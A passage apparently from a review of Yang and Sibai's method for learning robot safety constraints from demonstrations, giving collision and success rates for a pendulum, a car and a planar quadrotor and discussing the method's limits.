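| Inverted pendulum | 5.0%, 95.0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Planar quadrotor | 75.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

For the pendulum, a "collision" means leaving the permitted range of states. iDBF had a rate of 2.8% there and 65.7% on the quadrotor.

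Yang and Sibai describe their results as comparable to those with true labels, which is fair for the first three systems but not for the quadrotor. The shortcut causes part of the quadrotor's gap. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%, though training took about a quarter longer.

The tests also suited the method, because the demonstrators were safety filters around the same nominal controllers. Yang and Sibai note that if an expert departs from the nominal controller where that controller is safe, the learned constraint becomes too conservative. A human demonstrator would probably do this often. The results were sensitive to δ, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems.

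In the first system, the learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe but also wrongly marked distant areas that the demonstrations did not cover. The filtered robot still avoided every collision and reached its goal almost as often as with true labels, so it probably rarely needed to enter most of the wrongly marked areas.
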